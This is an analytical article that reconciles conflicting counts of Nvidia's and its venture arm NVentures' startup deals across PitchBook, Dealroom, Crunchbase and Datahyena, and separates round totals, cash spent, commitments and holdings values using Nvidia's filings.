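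PitchBook and two of its competitors, Dealroom and Crunchbase, compile funding rounds from announcements, filings and other sources, and their totals differ. Anyone quoting a deal count should state which investor it covers, whether it counts rounds or companies, which kinds of deal it includes, what period it covers, and when the tracker pulled the data.

### What each choice changes

The count usually depends most on whether it covers NVentures, Nvidia or both. In *Nvidia's AI empire*, a TechCrunch article that has gone through several versions, Temkin used PitchBook data to report 30 deals for NVentures in 2025 and nearly 67 for Nvidia without it. The sum, 97, is an upper limit because any round that both investors joined would be counted twice. Invezz's *How Nvidia is funding the AI boom with billions in global startups* (2026) gives the same two figures, but its phrase "NVentures alone"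 suggests that the 30 deals were part of the 67. A copy of the TechCrunch article on Appetizer Mobile (2026) states that the 67 does not include them.

The data vendor Datahyena avoids double counting in *A chipmaker was in one of every eleven $100M rounds*. It looked at 903 rounds of at least $100 million that were announced from October 2025 through September 2026 and for which it knew at least one investor. Nvidia joined 65 of them, and at least one of Nvidia and NVentures joined 79. So NVentures joined at least 14, and more if it also joined any of Nvidia's 65.

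Counting companies instead of rounds gives a smaller number because Nvidia has invested in some companies more than once. For example, by October 2025 it had invested in eight rounds at three companies: three at the French AI lab Mistral, three at the optical-chip company Ayar Labs and two at the robot maker Figure AI, according to that month's version of *Nvidia’s AI empire* (2025).

NVentures invested in PassiveLogic in 2022, but nothing confirms that it bought more shares in the company's September 2025 round. Existing investors often skip a round. For example, Nvidia joined a July 2025 round at the AI search company Perplexity but not the $200 million round two months later. Until PassiveLogic or Nvidia confirms a second purchase, the safest entry is one company and one deal, with the 2025 round noted as a possible follow-on.

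Counts also differ in which deals they include. Datahyena's $100 million threshold suits a study of very large rounds, but it would exclude most of NVentures' early investments. PassiveLogic's 2022 round and Flywheel's 2023 round were far below the threshold, and Seurat's $99 million round was just below it. Datahyena also leaves out debt, grants and money raised by listed companies. Some other counts include only AI companies, which could exclude a metal-printing company like Seurat.

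Part-year figures can make growth look like a decline. PitchBook had 24 NVentures deals for 2024 and 21 for 2025 as of October, but the 2025 figure reached 30 by the end of the year.

The last choice is which date's data to use, because trackers keep revising their counts for past years. In October 2025, PitchBook listed 48 deals for Nvidia in 2024, excluding those by NVentures. By early January 2026, it had raised that count to 54.

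### The published counts

TechCrunch first published its article in January 2025, and copies of several versions remain on other sites. EMEA Tribune's *Nvidia’s AI empire* copies the early-2025 text. A badly reworded copy on livesciencenet.pages.dev keeps that version's figures, including two NVentures deals in 2022.

The Financial Times has mostly used Dealroom data. *Nvidia Participates in 14 European Funding Rounds in 2025* gives Dealroom's latest annual total. Glasner used Crunchbase data in *Nvidia Sustains High Startup Investment Pace*, from September 2025. Clark combined PitchBook data with reporting by The Information in *Nvidia and the Corporate VC Boom Ahead*, apparently from 2023.

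| Source and date of data | Investor | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, early 2025 | NVentures | 2 | – | 24 | – |
| PitchBook, October 2025 | NVentures | 1 | – | – | 21 so far |
| PitchBook, January 2026 | NVentures | 1 | – | – | 30 |
| PitchBook, early 2025 | Nvidia without NVentures, AI only | – | 34 | 49 | 7 so far |
| PitchBook, October 2025 | Nvidia without NVentures | – | – | 48 | 50 so far |
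| PitchBook, early 2026 | Nvidia without NVentures | 12 | – | 54 | 67 |
| Dealroom, various dates | Nvidia; unclear whether NVentures is included | – | 35, later 39 | 50 | 86 |
| Crunchbase, September 2025 | Both | – | – | – | At least 42 so far |
| Clark | Unclear | – | About 20 so far | – | – |

The 2022 figure of 12 comes from Invezz, which does not specify whether that count includes NVentures' deals. It probably doesn't, because the other years in the series exclude them.

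### Why the figures differ

Many revisions add deals that a tracker missed the first time. A startup may announce a round months after closing it, or name only some of its investors. Such late or incomplete announcements probably explain most of the increase in the 2024 count from 48 to 54. Dealroom's 2023 figure rose in the same way. The Financial Times reported it as 35 in December 2023, before the year was over, and later as 39.

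Revisions can also remove deals, as when PitchBook cut its 2022 count for NVentures from two to one. The remaining deal is presumably PassiveLogic's, but NVentures seems to have had other holdings when that deal became public, so two may be more accurate. For Nvidia's 2024 deals, PitchBook counted 49 AI rounds in early 2025 but only 48 rounds of any kind in October. AI rounds can't outnumber all rounds, so either PitchBook removed or reclassified some deals, or TechCrunch described the first figure too narrowly.

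Trackers and journalists also mix up the two investors. The article with Dealroom's 2025 total attributes Nvidia's 14 European rounds that year to NVentures, but one of its main examples is a £500 million investment in the data-center company Nscale, far more than any sum reported for an NVentures deal. The European figures are still useful for Nvidia as a whole: one round in 2022, five in 2023, seven in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

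It is unclear how Dealroom counts NVentures' deals. Its total of 50 for 2024 is close to PitchBook's 54 for Nvidia without NVentures. Its total of 86 for 2025 is between PitchBook's 67 without NVentures and 97 with it. Dealroom may have captured a larger share of NVentures' deals in 2025, in which case its 72% increase partly reflects better coverage. PitchBook's total including NVentures rose only 24%, from 78 to 97.

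Crunchbase's count is lower than PitchBook's. Glasner's figure of at least 42 deals covers both investors up to September 2025, while PitchBook had counted 71 for both by October. PitchBook was adding fewer than two deals a week, so the few weeks between the articles explain only a small part of the gap. The rest must come from differences in coverage or in what each tracker counts as an investment.

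PitchBook's split between Nvidia and NVentures may be unreliable for 2023. In an article that December, Nvidia listed 14 corporate investments announced so far that year, while PitchBook counted 34 AI rounds for Nvidia, excluding NVentures. Nvidia may have left some investments off its list, and the article came out before the year ended, but neither seems likely to explain all 20 missing rounds. PitchBook may also have credited some NVentures rounds to the parent company. If so, its NVentures counts are too low, at least for that year.

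### A cross-check on the total

None of the three TechCrunch versions gives a 2023 figure for NVentures, because each compares the latest year with 2022. The figure can be estimated from Nvidia's article, in which the company reported 19 NVentures investments by December 2023. Subtracting the one or two that PitchBook has for 2022 leaves 17 or 18 for 2023. Adding the 14 corporate investments gives 31 or 32, which is consistent with Nvidia's statement in the same article that it had made "more than two dozen investments" that year.

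Adding PitchBook's 24 for 2024 and 30 for 2025 to Nvidia's 19 gives 73. Crunchbase listed 83 NVentures investments in early 2026.

A difference of ten is unsurprising. The count of 73 leaves out deals announced in the last weeks of 2023 or the first weeks of 2026, and PitchBook may since have found more deals for 2024, as it did for Nvidia's direct investments. Crunchbase may also have credited NVentures with some rounds that Nvidia joined directly. Both totals depend largely on the same announcements, so their rough agreement doesn't rule out unannounced deals.

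The number of companies must be lower than the number of rounds. CHARM Therapeutics alone probably accounts for two rounds, in 2023 and 2025.

### Counts for 2026

The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026*, citing the broadcaster CNBC, reported that Nvidia took part in roughly two dozen private startup rounds in the first four months of 2026. At that rate, Nvidia would reach about 72 for the year, slightly above PitchBook's count of 67 direct Nvidia deals in 2025. But the article doesn't separate NVentures' deals from Nvidia's direct ones, so its count may include deals that PitchBook's figure excludes.

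A PitchBook analyst gave Garfinkle a much lower number in November, counting investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, plus 27 other deals. The analyst was describing Nvidia's place in American AI, so the 27 probably exclude foreign companies and those outside AI. Datahyena found 79 rounds in twelve months, counting only those of $100 million or more. A quarter of that period falls in 2025, so 79 isn't a total for 2026.

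The best evidence for NVentures alone in this period is Datahyena's count of at least 14 large rounds. The count shows that NVentures was still active, but not whether it was investing faster than in 2025.

### Why growth from 1 to 30 is misleading

By PitchBook's latest figures, NVentures made 30 times as many deals in 2025 as in 2022. But it was only starting out in 2022, so almost any normal year would look like huge growth by comparison. If the earlier figure of two deals for 2022 is right, the multiple is 15.

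Nvidia as a whole was already investing. PitchBook's early-2025 data lists 38 AI deals by the company over four years, probably 2019 to 2022, or nine or ten a year. In 2022, Nvidia made 12 direct deals and NVentures made one, for a total of 13. In 2025, the total was 97, about seven times as many. NVentures accounted for only 29 of the 84 additional deals, and Nvidia's direct investments accounted for the other 55.

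Some NVentures deals may also have replaced investments that Nvidia's corporate development team would otherwise have made. Nobody outside Nvidia can measure how many, but each would raise NVentures' count without raising Nvidia's total.

### How much money Nvidia invested

Deal counts give a 1% stake in a small startup the same weight as a $30 billion investment in OpenAI. Nvidia's filings are the best source for dollar amounts, but people confuse several measures with one another.

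Struta put the total size of the rounds Nvidia joined in 2023 at more than $5 billion, including other investors' money. Nvidia itself spent $872 million in cash through both of its investing teams in the nine months to late October 2023. The periods differ by a few months, but most of the gap exists because Nvidia usually supplied only part of each round.

PitchBook's $189 billion for 2026 is probably a total of whole rounds too. Nvidia's accounts show $58.1 billion of share purchases in the nine months to October 25, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). Nvidia could not have spent the remaining $131 billion in less than three weeks.

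A third measure is the money Nvidia has committed to invest. The Next Web's total of $40 billion for the first four months of 2026 includes "up to" amounts, such as $3.2 billion for the glassmaker Corning, that Nvidia may pay later or not at all. As of July 26, Nvidia had another $25 billion in conditional commitments to buy stakes, and it expected to pay $18 billion of that by the end of January 2027.

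The value of Nvidia's holdings is a separate measure. Nvidia's quarterly filing (2026) reported that on July 26 it held $42.8 billion in listed companies, $51.2 billion in mostly private companies, and $5.0 billion in listed shares that it could not sell for some time. The total, $98.9 billion, is the source of the widely quoted $99 billion. Webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026) gives a newer total, for October 25, but leaves out any shares in the third category. Without those shares, the July total is $93.9 billion, so holdings rose about 17% in three months, rather than the 11% found by comparing the October total with $98.9 billion.

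| Date | Listed companies, $ billion | Private companies, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | – | 1.3 |
| January 2025 | – | 3.4 |
| January 2026 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| April 2026 | 30.2 | 43.4 |
| July 2026 | 42.8 | 51.2 |
| October 2026 | 44.2 | 65.5 |

The early figures for private companies come from edgar.tools' *Non-marketable Equity Securities* (2026), a copy of a note in Nvidia's annual report. The April figures come from Nvidia's filing for that quarter. The table leaves out the listed shares that Nvidia could not sell for some time. From April 2026 at the latest, the private column may also include some stakes in funds that finance data centers. These stakes were worth $3.3 billion in July.

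Nvidia's holdings can grow without new spending. It records private stakes at what it paid, then adjusts them when a new transaction reveals a different price or when a stake loses value. At the start of the first two fiscal quarters of 2026, its private shareholdings, excluding the data-center funds, stood at $22.3 billion. Over those quarters, Nvidia added $31.0 billion of investments and recorded $7.5 billion of gains. It also moved $12.7 billion out of the category, mainly because some of the companies had gone public, and wrote off $0.2 billion. The total therefore rose by $25.6 billion to $47.9 billion, an increase more than $5 billion smaller than what Nvidia spent on private companies.

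The amount Nvidia invests has also grown much faster than the number of deals, because it has been making much larger investments. Its net additions to private stakes rose from $1.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025 to $17.4 billion in the next one, about thirteen times as much. Over roughly the same two years, PitchBook's combined deal count rose by a quarter.

### NVentures' share of the money

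Nvidia's accounts combine the parent company with its wholly owned subsidiaries. NVentures LLC is almost certainly one of these, since it has no known outside investors. Nvidia gives no separate figure for it in the July 2026 balance sheet, cash flow statement or notes on investments. In its November commentary on the results, quoted by Osmonbekov, Nvidia said its investments focused on leading AI labs, "infrastructure financiers, and other private companies." Most of NVentures' portfolio would belong in the last group, along with many of Nvidia's direct investments.

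By January 2025, NVentures had made about 43 investments, if Nvidia's count of 19 is added to PitchBook's 24. That month, Nvidia valued all its private stakes at $3.4 billion, including direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI and xAI. The recorded value of NVentures' private holdings was therefore below $3.4 billion, and probably well below. The holdings' market value could have been higher, since Nvidia doesn't raise the recorded value of a private stake until a transaction reveals a new price.

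No similarly useful limit exists for 2026, because NVentures has joined larger rounds, mostly for undisclosed sums. Its share of the $65.5 billion is probably small, since the $30 billion OpenAI investment alone is nearly half of that total.
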